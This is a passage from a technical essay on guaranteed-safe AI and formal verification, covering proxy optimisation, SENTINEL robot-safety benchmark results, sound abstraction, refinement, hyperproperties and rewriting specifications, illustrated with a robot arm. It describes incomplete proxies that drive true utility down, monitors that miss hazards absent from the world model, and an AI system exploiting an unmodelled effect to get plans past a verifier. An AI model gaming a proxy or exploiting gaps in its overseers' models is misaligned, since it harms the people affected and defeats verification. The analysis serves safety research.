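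The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. If the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, utility is 16. As the system shifts resources towards the two attributes in the proxy, utility can rise to 20, when each attribute is 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when those two receive all the resources.

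The main theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. For every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that a large enough change in any direction makes the state impossible or lowers its utility below u. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the guarantee fails without the condition.

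For a simple case, let x be the arm's output and y the workers' safety, in arbitrary units, with x + y at most 10 and

U = 2 − 2^(−x) − 2^(−y)

At x = y = 5, utility is about 1.94. A robot that maximises only output, x, can go on to x = 20 and y = −10, where utility is about −1,022. The extra 15 units of output add only 0.03 to utility.

The theorem does not apply to every omission. If U were x + y, each gain in output would offset the loss in safety, and utility would stay at 10. The theorem also assumes that the attributes compete for resources and that the robot never stops optimising. In the recommendation example, stopping early would have left people better off.

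The theorem is also about objectives, whereas a safety specification is a constraint. A rule that y must be at least 4 would protect y from this robot. But the robot still has a task to optimise, so a planner may sacrifice any attribute that neither the task nor the specification covers.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to avoid the loss. In the first, the robot keeps all omitted attributes constant. Gains on a suitable proxy are then real gains, but it is hard to make a robot preserve attributes that its objective doesn't list. In the second, a person keeps updating the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most. This works for small steps if the robot wastes no resources. Without that assumption, the safest policy is to switch the robot off immediately. The person also has to notice changes in attributes that the proxy leaves out, such as workers starting to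 pull their hands back when the arm moves.

### What a household simulator can check

A simulator is a world model with fixed variables, so the expressibility condition applies directly to robot tests run in simulation. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models that control simulated household robots. It expresses safety rules in temporal logic and checks whether a model translates the rules correctly and whether its plans and the resulting movements obey them.

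They restricted these rules to what current simulators can "faithfully support". This excludes deadlines and detailed physical conditions, such as heat exposure and object deformation. The rules can require a robot to turn a stove off eventually, but not within ten minutes, so a robot that leaves the stove on for nine hours can still pass. One rule forbids drinking a liquid labelled "hot", but the label does not distinguish tea at 60 °C from water at 95 °C.

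The restriction makes sense, because in a simulator where nothing gets hot, a rule against touching hot objects would hold in every run and the robot would get a perfect score. But anyone who uses the scores needs to know which hazards the rules leave out.

Checking some rules also requires more detail than a plan contains. "Put the kettle on the stove" does not specify a distance, so a check of the plan can't detect that the kettle will end up too close to a phone. In the tests, 91.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's plans were safe but only 55.0% of its trajectories were. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 89.9% and 67.3%. Zhan and colleagues used different simulators and tasks for the two checks, so the coarseness of the plans may explain only part of the difference.

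### Adding variables or assuming the worst

The most direct remedy is to add the missing variable, h, to the arm's model, which can then express the harm exactly, with a threshold of 0.5 metres. A simpler variable may be enough. Suppose the person can hold a pair of handles, and while both hands are on them, no part of the body is more than 0.2 metres closer to the tool than the torso. With a yes-or-no variable for "both hands are on the handles", the threshold can drop from 1.2 to 0.7 metres whenever the variable is true.

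If a detailed model already exists, a program can find which distinctions the coarse one needs. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, describes a method in which a verifier looks for violations in the coarse model. If the detailed model could not produce a violation, the program refines the coarse model to remove it. The method can only add distinctions that the detailed model already has, so it would not have added a cache to a processor model that lacked one.

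Someone also has to know how the new variable behaves. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes work to prove that seL4 prevents timing leaks. Each part of the processor's internal state must either belong to one program at a time or return to a predictable condition before the next program runs. The x86 and Arm processors tested had no instruction to clear some of these parts. An experimental processor, developed with ETH Zürich, has the necessary features. For older hardware, the researchers found one software substitute infeasible to verify without an accurate model of how the caches choose which data to discard, which manufacturers may not want to reveal.

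A modeller who does not know how a hidden quantity behaves can let it take any possible value. The threshold of 1.2 metres comes from letting the hand be in any possible position. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues apply the same method to Spectre by treating the processor's predictions as an extra input that the attacker chooses. They prove that a program is secure against Spectre if and only if the version with the extra input is secure in the ordinary sense, so engineers can keep using their existing tools. The method loses no precision here, because the definition of security against Spectre already assumes that the attacker controls every prediction.

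This approach works less well when the hidden quantity can change in almost any way. *Verifying Programs Under Custom Application-Specific Execution Models* (2018) models Rowhammer by allowing faulty writes in one region of memory while assuming that the rest is reliable. If any bit could flip at any time, hardly any program would be provably safe. Assuming that the glue nozzle is always hot barely restricts the arm, since the cover can close whenever someone is near, but assuming that every surface may be hot would stop the arm from handing anybody a part.

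### Limiting where the system operates and watching it run

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification based on physical theory should also forbid the system from leaving the domain where the theory is known to be accurate. At the bench, a similar rule could limit the arm to tools from an approved list. Someone would then have to examine the glue nozzle before the arm could use it, even though the model has no variable for temperature.

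However, the boundary of the safe domain can move. A memory chip is safe from Rowhammer as long as no row is read more than a certain number of times in a short period, so a system could enforce a limit on reads. But *HammerSim* (2026) notes that this threshold falls as chips become denser. A limit that was safe for an old chip may be too high for its replacement.

A system can also check its model while it operates. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring for signs that the world model is inaccurate and switching to a trusted backup controller if they appear. They also propose limiting how long the system can run before the next verification. In the burn example, however, d and v change exactly as the model predicts, so a monitor that checks only those variables raises no alarm.

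Zhan and colleagues encountered this limit in tasks where robots had to carry a lit candle without bringing it within 0.5 metres of anything flammable. In 100 runs, GPT-5 never completed a task safely. The researchers added a check that puts the candle out when a flammable object comes into view nearby. This helped when the object was clearly visible, but most of the tasks still failed, partly because towels and paper were outside the camera's view. A monitor is more useful if it has information that the model lacks. Even a stop button can supply such information, because a worker who feels a burn can press it.

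### Nobody can list what is missing

Most of these remedies require somebody to think of the missing quantity first, and critics can reasonably object that nobody can list every such quantity. According to *CAn't Touch This* (2016), Rowhammer surprised hardware manufacturers because the fault does not appear in normal operation. Even extensive testing under normal conditions would not have revealed it.

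Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safe AI relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The developers of seL4 similarly argue that a list of assumptions leaves people with a few specific points to check instead of thousands of lines of code. Their list includes an assumption they know is false about information channels, so users have a warning even about channels nobody has identified.

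Some protections also work without a list of hazards. A fence around the arm protects people from a hot nozzle, a dropped workpiece and perhaps hazards that nobody has thought of. Clearing all of a processor's internal state between programs would block leaks through parts that no attacker has used yet. Such measures are expensive, and a fence also prevents the arm from working beside a person.

The reply succeeds as a comparison with less formal methods, which have the same blind spots but no written record of them. It does not show that the list of assumptions is complete enough for a dangerous system. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the AI system may have such a model while the verifier does not. Rowhammer became publicly known in 2014, and within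 about a year researchers had used it to take over a computer. An AI system that discovered a similar effect on its own could find plans that the verifier approves because the verifier's model has no variable for the effect.

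## What stays proved when a model is made coarser or finer

A model can have all the right variables and still be too detailed for a verifier to check. Engineers then prove the rule in a coarser model and have to show that the result also holds in the detailed one. When they add detail to a model after proving something about it, they likewise have to show that the result still holds.

### Step then abstract, abstract then step

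One model simulates another if it can match every step of the other with a step of its own. A sound abstraction is a coarse model that simulates the detailed one. Dalrymple and colleagues define it in a footnote by the condition

f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

Here f is a step of the detailed model, g is a step of the coarse model, and a is the abstraction map. Both sides read from left to right. On the left, the detailed model takes a step and the map translates the result. On the right, the map translates the current state and the coarse model then takes a step. The sign ⪯ means that everything possible on the left is also possible on the right.

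Suppose the robot arm approaches the person at 1 metre per second and each step lasts 0.1 seconds, so d falls by 0.1 metres per step. The coarse model divides d into cells 0.2 metres wide, from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.7, 0.7 to 0.9 and so on. A step from d = 0.72 leads to 0.62, which is in the cell from 0.5 to 0.7. If we apply the map before the step instead, 0.72 is in the cell from 0.7 to 0.9, so the coarse model must allow a step from that cell to the one below. It must also allow d to stay in the same cell, because a step from 0.88 leads to 0.78. The coarse model may allow further steps that the arm never takes. These extra steps can make a true rule impossible to prove, but they don't make any false rule provable.

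(The names can confuse. Dalrymple and colleagues give "reverse simulation" as another name for sound abstraction. Peper, Gast and colleagues (2026), in *S^3*, use it for the opposite requirement, that the detailed model match the coarse one.)

### Why a proof about all trajectories carries over

Suppose a verifier has proved "always P" in a sound abstraction that maps each detailed state to exactly one cell, and P counts as true in a cell only if it is true of every detailed state in that cell. Take any trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂, … of the detailed model.

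1. The coarse model allows a(x₀) as a starting state, because it has to include the cell of every detailed starting state.
2. The detailed model can step from x₀ to x₁, so the coarse model can step from a(x₀) to a(x₁). The same holds for every later step.
3. The sequence a(x₀), a(x₁), a(x₂), … is therefore a trajectory of the coarse model, and P is true in each of its cells.
4. P is then true of x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on.

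The same argument covers any rule that applies to each trajectory separately, such as "the arm eventually stops".

Engineers can also use this result to decide whether an old proof still holds in a more detailed model. If they add the nozzle's temperature and leave the behaviour of d and v unchanged, the old model is a sound abstraction of the new one, and the proof of the speed rule still holds. They have no proof about burns yet, but they can now write a rule about them. If the old model has the person standing still and the new one lets the person walk, the old model doesn't allow everything that can happen in the new one, so the proof for the controller that begins to brake at 0.8 metres no longer applies.

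### Why "some trajectory exists" does not carry over

Consider a detailed model with three states:

- r: the arm is running and its stop button works
- j: the arm is running and its stop button has jammed
- s: the arm has stopped

From r, the arm can keep running or stop, but from j it can only keep running. A coarse model that merges r and j into "running" must allow both continuations, so it has a trajectory from "running" to "stopped". The statement "the arm can still stop" is therefore true of "running" in the coarse model but false of j in the detailed model.

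A statement of this kind carries over if the detailed model can match every coarse step from every state in the cell. If each model can match the other's steps in this way, which logicians call bisimulation, both kinds of statement carry over. But bisimulation allows much less simplification. In this example, it would require keeping r and j separate.

Human control involves both kinds of statement, because the person needs some action that works whatever the arm does. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, describes a logic for such statements that treats the possible trajectories as outcomes of a game. The matching condition for games is alternating simulation. For every action the person has in the coarse model, they must have an action in each corresponding detailed state, and every result of that detailed action must match a result that the coarse model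 allows.

Suppose the coarse model has an action "press the button" that always leads from "running" to "stopped". In j, no action by the person stops the arm, so the condition fails. To repair the model, the engineer must let "press the button" lead to either "running" or "stopped". The verifier can then no longer prove that the person can force a stop. This is the correct result, because the button may have jammed.

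Alternating simulation lets engineers convert any controller for the coarse model into one for the detailed model. Calbert, Girard and Jungers (2024), in *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control*, trace this result to work from 1998. They add that the conversion can take a lot of computation. It can also require information that the coarse model leaves out. Suppose the arm has two modes. A red button stops it in one mode, and a blue button stops it in the other. The coarse model merges the modes and has a single action, "stop". Alternating simulation holds because each mode has a button that works, but a person who cannot see the mode doesn't know which button to press.

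*Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) proposes a stricter relation to avoid this problem, requiring the same action to work in every detailed state that shares a coarse state. A controller then only has to look up the current coarse state and give the command that the coarse controller gives for it. The person at the bench would have one stop button that works in both modes. The stricter relation rules out some useful controllers, since the command cannot vary within a coarse state.

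### A false alarm and a split cell

A coarse model can allow behaviour that the detailed model does not. If that behaviour breaks the rule, the violation is a false alarm. Clarke and colleagues' counterexample-guided refinement removes such alarms by adding detail to the coarse model.

Suppose the person stands still and the arm reads d every 0.1 seconds. It moves at 1 metre per second until a reading is below 0.9 metres, then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. Its speed falls to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 metres per second over the next three steps, while the tool travels 0.0875, 0.0625 and 0.0375 metres. The coarse model tracks the speed exactly but records only the cell of d. The verifier finds this trajectory:

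| Speed (m/s) | Cell of d in the coarse model (m) | Lowest d possible in the detailed model (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.55 |

The last row breaks the arm's rule, because the tool moves at 0.5 metres per second with d below 0.5. But the detailed model never reaches that cell at that speed, even if braking begins at the bottom of the starting cell. This false alarm arises because the coarse model does not record where d is within the cell from 0.5 to 0.7.

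At 0.75 metres per second, the arm can reach only the part of this cell above 0.6125 metres. It can go below 0.5 metres on the next step only from the part below 0.5625. *Correctness Kernels of Abstract Interpretations* (2009) calls states "dead-end" if they are reachable but harmless, "bad" if they lead to the violation, and "irrelevant" otherwise. A split has to separate the dead-end states from the bad ones. The usual method groups the irrelevant states with the bad ones, which would put the split at 0.6125 metres, but a split at 0.6 also works.

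After the split, the coarse model can reach only the upper half of the cell at 0.75 metres per second. From there, the next step leads to 0.5375 metres or more, and one step later the speed has dropped to 0.25 metres per second. No reachable coarse state now breaks the rule at a reading, so the proof succeeds with one extra cell.

If the person can walk towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, an alarm can be genuine. The distance between them can fall from 0.9 to 0.64 metres between two readings, and then to 0.39 metres during the first braking step, when the arm is still moving at 0.75 metres per second. No split removes this trajectory, because the detailed model contains it, so the engineer has to change the controller.

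Verification usually starts from a very coarse model. According to *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026), it can start with no predicates and add them as false alarms appear. Probabilistic models are harder to refine because their counterexamples can be branching structures instead of single paths. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) finds that one refinement step may have to split several coarse states.

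Peper and colleagues instead adjusted the widths of all cells together to reduce false behaviour. Every grid they consider yields a sound abstraction, so a poor choice of widths only makes the abstraction less precise. They took the region where a property holds and measured how much of it each method could prove. For a simulated vehicle with about a million cells, counterexample-guided refinement proved 45% of the region in 71 minutes, and the adjusted grid proved 79% in 18 minutes. A simpler method that only tunes the proportions of the cells proved 81%. For a car that has to climb out of a valley, with about 10,000 cells, refinement proved 44% and the adjusted grid 30%, although refinement took about five times as long. A failed proof is weak evidence of danger, because all three methods left out many safe states.

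More cells would help, but their number grows quickly with the number of variables. Dividing each of six variables into ten cells gives a million states. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (2025) derives a lower bound on how many coarse states any method needs to keep the average error below a given level, so choosing the cells better cannot reduce their number below that bound.

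### Models that match only approximately

Suppose the coarse model's distance, d̂, never differs from the detailed model's d by more than 0.1 metres. To show that d is always at least 0.5, the engineer proves that d̂ is always at least 0.6. For the arm's speed rule, the margin goes into the condition, as it did for a sensor that misreads d by up to 0.1 metres:

□(d̂ < 0.6 → v ≤ 0.25)

If the speeds can also differ by 0.02 metres per second, the engineer has to prove a limit of 0.23.

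To establish the 0.1-metre bound, the engineer needs an approximate simulation, which is a pairing of detailed and coarse states in which the two distances differ by at most 0.1 metres. For every detailed step, some coarse step must lead to another such pair. The earlier proof then works with "within 0.1 metres" in place of an exact match.

Small errors per step do not guarantee such a bound. Suppose each step adds an error of up to 0.01 metres. If earlier errors persist, the total can reach 0.1 metres after ten steps (one second). If a feedback controller shrinks earlier errors by 10% per step, the total never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 metres, however long the shift. If earlier errors grow by 10% per step, the total can exceed 11 metres after 50 steps, which is too large for the proof to be useful.

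Sometimes the error between the two models needs a bound in only one direction. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) uses the same step-by-step argument for systems whose output may exceed the coarse model's by at most ε. If the gripping force in the detailed model can be at most 5 newtons above the force in the coarse model, a proof that the force never exceeds 135 newtons in the coarse model shows that it never exceeds 140 in the detailed one. The proof doesn't need a limit on how far the detailed model's force can fall below the coarse model's.

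A margin works for a distance or a force but not for a true-or-false predicate such as "the cover is closed", so the two models have to agree exactly on whether the predicate holds.

### Probabilities and long horizons

Engineers can sometimes merge states in a probabilistic model without introducing error, which is called lumping. All states within a group must have the same total probability of moving into each of the other groups. Suppose the person works either to the left or to the right of the arm, and the probability of touching the tool is 0.0001 per minute on both sides. Engineers can then merge the two positions.

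If the probability is 0.0002 on the right, no single number is correct for the merged state. An interval model gives the range from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and the verifier uses the worst value at each step. It can therefore guarantee only a 0.908 probability of an eight-hour shift without contact, even for a person who always stands on the left, for whom the true probability is 0.953. The interval is a simple case of the sets of probability distributions that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend for world models.

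Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, learn such intervals from observed steps of a system whose equations are unknown. Their method requires a known limit on how strongly the next state can depend on the present one. For each observed step, they use this limit to calculate a box that contains every state the system could have reached from anywhere in the same cell under the same random disturbance. They then count how many boxes lie entirely within each target cell and how many touch it. These counts give lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching that cell. All the bounds are correct at once with a probability of at least 95%.

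The method also assumes that the random disturbances to different coordinates are independent, so it can estimate one coordinate at a time. In one test, a simulated vehicle had to reach a goal and avoid an obstacle. These are the lowest probabilities of success that the method could guarantee, compared with an earlier method that estimates all coordinates together:

| Samples per cell and action | All coordinates together | One coordinate at a time |
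|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.09% | 26.8% |
| 5,000 | 56.3% | 76.0% |
| 25,000 | 86.1% | 92.2% |

The vehicle is the same throughout, so the improvement down each column comes only from more data. For a robot with four state variables, the new method guaranteed 86.8%, while the earlier one ran out of memory. That result required 25,000 samples for each of nine actions in each of 810,000 cells, or about 182 billion steps. At one second per step, a real robot would take about 5,800 years to collect them, so the method currently needs a simulator for systems of this size.

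Nazeri and colleagues also point out that a finite sample cannot prove that a step is impossible, so every upper bound on a step's probability is above zero. If each step might lead to a forbidden state with even a tiny probability, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for ever is zero. An "always" rule therefore needs a time limit before such a model can support a useful guarantee.

Another line of work trains a neural network to produce the coarse states and then measures the error. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez's *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) reserves part of each coarse state for an exact copy of the predicates, so the two models cannot disagree on them. The average difference in behaviour between the models is at most

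(L_R + γ·L_P) / (1 − γ)

where L_R is the average error in one step's reward, L_P is the average error in one step's transition probabilities, and γ is a discount that gives later events less weight. With γ = 0.99, the division multiplies the one-step errors by 100.

For a simulated cart that balances a pole, the measured upper limits on the errors were 0.005 and 0.40, which gives a bound of about 40. Across the five test systems, the bound ranges from 15 to 68. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a bound this large would not constrain the error in a probability. In the learned model of the cart, the verified (discounted) probability of failure was about 3%, but the bound does not rule out a much higher probability for the original system. The actual error may well be far smaller than the bound, but nobody can rely on that in a proof.

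An average error also depends on where the system goes. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a delivery robot that trains in a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the training data include none of the forklifts that use it. Delgrange considers current error estimates too conservative and too static for such cases, and proposes updating them while the robot works. The verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data.

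### Secrets that a refinement can reveal

Some rules compare trajectories with one another, so they can't be checked one trajectory at a time. Suppose a display on the arm shows "slow" or "fast", and some workers have a hand injury that they want to keep private. In the coarse model, either word can appear for any worker, so someone who sees "slow" can't tell whether the worker is injured.

A programmer then writes software that shows "slow" for injured workers and "fast" for everyone else. The coarse model allows every trajectory of the software, so it is still a sound abstraction. But the display now reveals who is injured. Secrecy held in the coarse model only because that model also allowed trajectories that the software rules out.

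Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a condition on a whole set of trajectories. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications to contain hyperproperties, but sound abstraction as they define it does not preserve all of them. A specification that includes privacy, which is a hyperproperty, therefore needs more than a world model that soundly abstracts the laws of physics.

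Engineers can often avoid the problem by stating the rule differently. The rule "for every trajectory with an injured worker, there is one with an uninjured worker and the same display" depends on a trajectory existing, as "the arm can still stop" does. The stricter rule "any two trajectories that differ only in the worker's health have the same display" applies to all pairs, so it still holds when refinement removes trajectories. The coarse model in the example fails this rule because it lets the display vary freely, so the engineer has to decide what determines the display before the proof.

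### Interventions at two levels

The causal definitions of harm require still more, because the coarse model has to remain correct when somebody intervenes on its variables.

Suppose the glue nozzle has two heaters, one in the tip and one inside the housing. The tip burns skin if its heater receives at least 40 watts. The arm normally divides the power equally between them, so a coarse model that includes only the total power, W, predicts a burn whenever somebody touches the tip and W is at least 80 watts. This prediction is always correct in normal operation.

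Now suppose we set W to 100 watts. The coarse model predicts a burn on contact. In the detailed model, the result depends on how the power is split between the heaters. If each heater gets 50 watts, the tip burns, but if all 100 watts go to the housing, it doesn't. Setting W to 100 rather than 0 therefore has no single effect, and we can't say whether it harmed the person without knowing the split.

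A sound abstraction could let W = 100 lead either to a burn or to no burn. This would be enough for a rule that forbids every possible burn, but not for a causal verdict, which requires a definite answer about what would otherwise have happened.

Paul Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a condition for such cases in 2017. Each detailed intervention the modeller wants to consider corresponds to a coarse one. Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same probabilities as translating first and then intervening in the coarse model. This resembles the comparison between "step then abstract" and "abstract then step", except that the two sides must be equal.

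Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern found this condition too weak because a convenient choice of probabilities can hide a difference between the models. For example, if the power is always divided equally, comparing probabilities may not reveal that the division matters. They therefore require the match to hold for all probabilities of the outside conditions. In their stricter definitions, the map between states also determines which interventions correspond, so the modeller cannot choose convenient pairs.

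For the nozzle, the engineer can keep the coarse model by allowing only interventions that divide the power equally. "Set W to 100" then always means 50 watts for each heater, and the coarse and fine models' predictions agree. This is reasonable if the hardware connects both heaters to one switch. If the arm's software can control them separately, it can heat the tip alone with 60 watts, which burns anyone who touches it, although the coarse model predicts no burn below 80 watts. The engineer then has to model the tip's power as a separate variable.

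## Rewriting a specification when variables are split, merged or redefined

An engineer who splits the nozzle's total power into two variables also has to rewrite every rule that mentions the total. The formal definition of guaranteed safe AI gives no method for this. Dalrymple and colleagues fix one set of states, S, for every world model. The function ψ can therefore score a system under two models that make different predictions about the same states, but it is undefined for a model with different states. Someone has to write a new ψ for that model, and the definition doesn't specify how it should relate to the old one.

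### Rules go forwards, trajectories go backwards

Computer scientists faced a similar problem in the late 1970s, when they were specifying programs in many different logics and combining small specifications into large ones. This often meant renaming or adding symbols. *Institutions* (Goguen and Burstall, 1992) states what must hold when a vocabulary changes.

Suppose a new camera at the bench measures three distances from the tool, d_head, d_torso and d_hand, and the engineers want to drop the old variable d. A vocabulary map specifies what each old symbol becomes. One possible map replaces d with the smallest of the three distances and leaves v alone. It turns the arm's rule into

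□(min(d_head, d_torso, d_hand) < 0.5 → v ≤ 0.25)

The same map that rewrites old rules in the new variables also converts any new trajectory into the old variables, because a program can compute d from the three distances. Old trajectories cannot be converted into the new variables, because a record of d = 0.8 does not give the three distances.

The satisfaction condition requires the two translations to agree. For every old rule e and every new trajectory m′,

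m′ ⊨ new(e) if and only if old(m′) ⊨ e

Here ⊨ means "satisfies", new(e) is the translated rule, and old(m′) is the new trajectory described in the old vocabulary. Goguen and Burstall's slogan for this is "Truth is invariant under change of notation."

The condition can fail if different people convert the rules and the data. Suppose one engineer rewrites the rule with the smallest distance, while another writes a log converter that computes d from d_torso. The tool moves at 0.8 metres per second, 0.8 metres from a person's torso and 0.3 metres from their hand. The new rule forbids this, but an auditor who checks the converted log against the old rule finds no violation, because d is 0.8 metres in that log. If both engineers use the same map, "d < 0.5" is true in the converted log exactly when its rewritten version is true in the original log. The same holds for every formula built from such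 predicates with "not", "if" and "always".

### Splitting one distance into three

Other maps also meet the satisfaction condition. An engineer could replace d with d_torso or with the largest of the three distances. The latter would slow the arm only when every part of the body is near. The engineer could also set a separate limit for each part. The table uses the illustrative limits calculated earlier for a body part that can recoil, which are 0.13 metres per second near the head, 0.54 near the torso and 1.35 near a hand.

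| Situation | Head, torso, hand (m) | Speed (m/s) | Slow if the torso is near | Slow if some part is near | Slow if every part is near | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching out | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.8 | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Bending over | 0.4, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.2 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Leaning on the bench | 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

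It is easy to choose the wrong rule because "the limit applies to every part" sounds almost identical to "slow if every part is near". The first means that one near hand is enough to slow the arm, so it is the same rule as "slow if some part is near". The second allows all three situations in the table.

The satisfaction condition only requires the engineer to apply one map consistently, so it does not determine which map to use. The faithful map depends on what d used to mean. If the old sensor measured the distance to the torso, the faithful translation uses d_torso and, like the old rule, fails to protect an outstretched hand. Someone who wants to protect the hand has to change the rule deliberately.

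Separate limits are a new rule rather than a translation of the first one. The translated rule allows a speed of 0.2 metres per second everywhere, whatever distance replaces d, whereas the separate limits forbid that speed near the head. The engineer therefore needs injury data to justify them, just as the first rule did.

### Which proofs survive

Goguen and Burstall prove that if a set of assumptions implies a rule, the translated assumptions imply the translated rule. An engineer who splits d can therefore reuse the old proof and only has to check that each translated assumption is true in the new model.

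This check can fail even when the translated rule is correct. The old model assumes that the person approaches at a walking speed of at most 1.6 metres per second. After the split, the corresponding assumption is that no part of the body approaches faster than that. If a hand can reach forward at 2 metres per second, it covers 0.6 metres instead of 0.48 in the 0.3 seconds that the arm needs to slow down, so the arm has to begin braking at about 1.29 metres rather than 1.17. A controller that begins braking at 1.17 metres therefore satisfies the old rule but can violate the new one.

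New variables also bring new assumptions, which can affect old rules. Logicians call an extension conservative if it implies nothing new about the old symbols. *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies* (Botoeva, Konev and colleagues, 2018) surveys methods for checking this in ontologies like the earlier one for urban traffic. For example, the medical ontology SNOMED CT has more than 300,000 terms, and an editor who adds 50 wants to be sure that the meaning of unrelated terms stays the same.

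Adding a pure definition is always safe. If the engineer defines "near" as d < 0.5, no new fact about d follows. But suppose the engineer adds the nozzle's temperature with two assumptions: the nozzle is hot whenever the arm is on, and nobody comes within 1 metre of a hot nozzle. These imply that d is at least 1 whenever the arm is on. The verifier can now prove the speed rule for any controller, however fast it moves the tool beside a person, because in the model nobody is near while the arm is on. A conservativity check would report "d is at least 1 while the arm is on" as a new statement about an old variable, and anyone who has seen the bench would know it is false.

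A failed check doesn't always mean the engineer made a mistake, since they may have learned something true about d. Whether a check passes also depends on the logic it uses. In an example from Botoeva and colleagues, an editor adds the term "food" and states that every human eats some food and that any food that is a plant is vegetarian. These statements imply that a person who eats only plants eats something vegetarian, which is new information about the old terms because it doesn't mention food. A check in a simple logic that cannot express "only" would not detect this and would class the extension as conservative. The check should therefore use a logic at least as expressive as the one in which people write the safety rules. More expressive logics make the check harder, and for some versions of the problem no algorithm can always give the answer.

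### Merging speed and force into a risk class

Suppose the engineers replace speed (v) and gripping force (F) with a single risk class, which is "low" if v is at most 0.25 metres per second and F is at most 60 newtons, and "high" otherwise. Because they define the class from v and F, any rule about the class can be translated into a rule about those variables. The old rules, however, can't be translated into rules about the class. For example, the speed rule allows an arm to stand still beside a person while gripping an 8-kilogram part with 78 newtons, but forbids it to swing an empty gripper there at 0.8 metres per second. Both arms are in the "high" class, so a rule that uses only the class can't allow one and forbid the other.

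The engineers can only approximate the speed rule, and there are two best approximations:

- The weakest sufficient condition is the least strict new rule that guarantees the old one. Here it is "if d is below 0.5, the risk class is low".
- The strongest necessary condition is the strictest new rule that the old one guarantees. Here it forbids nothing, because a high-risk arm may be standing still.

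The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced both notions in 1975. Safety normally requires the weakest sufficient condition, which over-approximates the harmful set. Here, that condition would stop the arm from holding a heavy part anywhere near the person. Two classes, one for speed and one for force, would keep both old rules exact.

Using search and replace on both terms is worse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Institution Theory* gives an example in which a map sends two symbols to one, so that "not p₁, and p₂" becomes the contradiction "not p, and p". At the bench, "while it holds a heavy part, the arm grips hard and does not move fast" would become "while it holds a heavy part, the arm is high-risk and is not high-risk". If this sentence is a rule, no controller that ever lifts a heavy part can satisfy it. If it is an assumption, the verifier can prove anything about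 the times when the arm holds one. The satisfaction condition still holds, because the map amounts to assuming that the arm moves fast exactly when it grips hard.

### Forgetting a symbol

Sometimes a variable disappears altogether. Suppose the supplier stops making the sensor that reports whether the nozzle's cover is closed, so the engineers have to remove c from the model. The model contains two statements about it:

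- If someone is near, the cover is closed: n → c
- While the cover is closed, no glue flows: c → ¬g

If the engineers delete both lines, they also lose a fact that follows from them, that no glue flows while someone is near. Logicians have an operation called forgetting that keeps such facts. To forget c in a formula φ, they substitute "false" for c, then "true", and join the results with "or":

φ[c/false] ∨ φ[c/true]

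The two statements reduce to "nobody is near" when c is false and to "no glue flows" when c is true. Joining these with "or" gives "nobody is near or no glue flows", the strongest necessary condition without c. This condition is not enough to prevent burns, because an uncovered nozzle can be hot when no glue flows. The weakest condition that guarantees the first statement is that nobody comes near, since without the sensor nothing in the model shows that the cover is closed. The arm cannot keep people away, so the engineers need another sensor or a fence.

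The substitution works for a single state, but a cover can open and close during a trajectory. Feng, Acar and colleagues (2020), in *On Sufficient and Necessary Conditions in Bounded CTL*, extend forgetting to computation tree logic, which can express statements such as "the person can still stop the arm". In their example, a car factory stops making sports cars and wants to remove them from its model and requirements. A requirement such as "a decision always follows the production of a sedan" keeps its truth value after the removal. They prove that, if formulas have bounded length, the result of forgetting can always be written in the same logic.

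### Redefining a symbol without changing the text

The hardest change to notice leaves every rule as it was. When the sensor measured the distance to the torso, the arm's rule had a threshold of 1.2 metres, which allowed for a hand that could reach 0.7 metres further. Suppose the engineers install a camera that measures the distance to the nearest part of the body and call this distance d as well. The rule still reads

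□(d < 1.2 → v ≤ 0.25)

but it now slows the arm whenever any part of the body is within 1.2 metres. If a person's torso is 1.5 metres from the tool and their hand is 0.9 metres away, the arm used to move at full speed and now crawls. The opposite replacement, a torso sensor under a rule written for the nearest part, brings back the danger to an outstretched hand.

The engineers can make the change visible by using two names, d_torso and d_near, and recording how they are related:

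d_torso − 0.7 ≤ d_near ≤ d_torso

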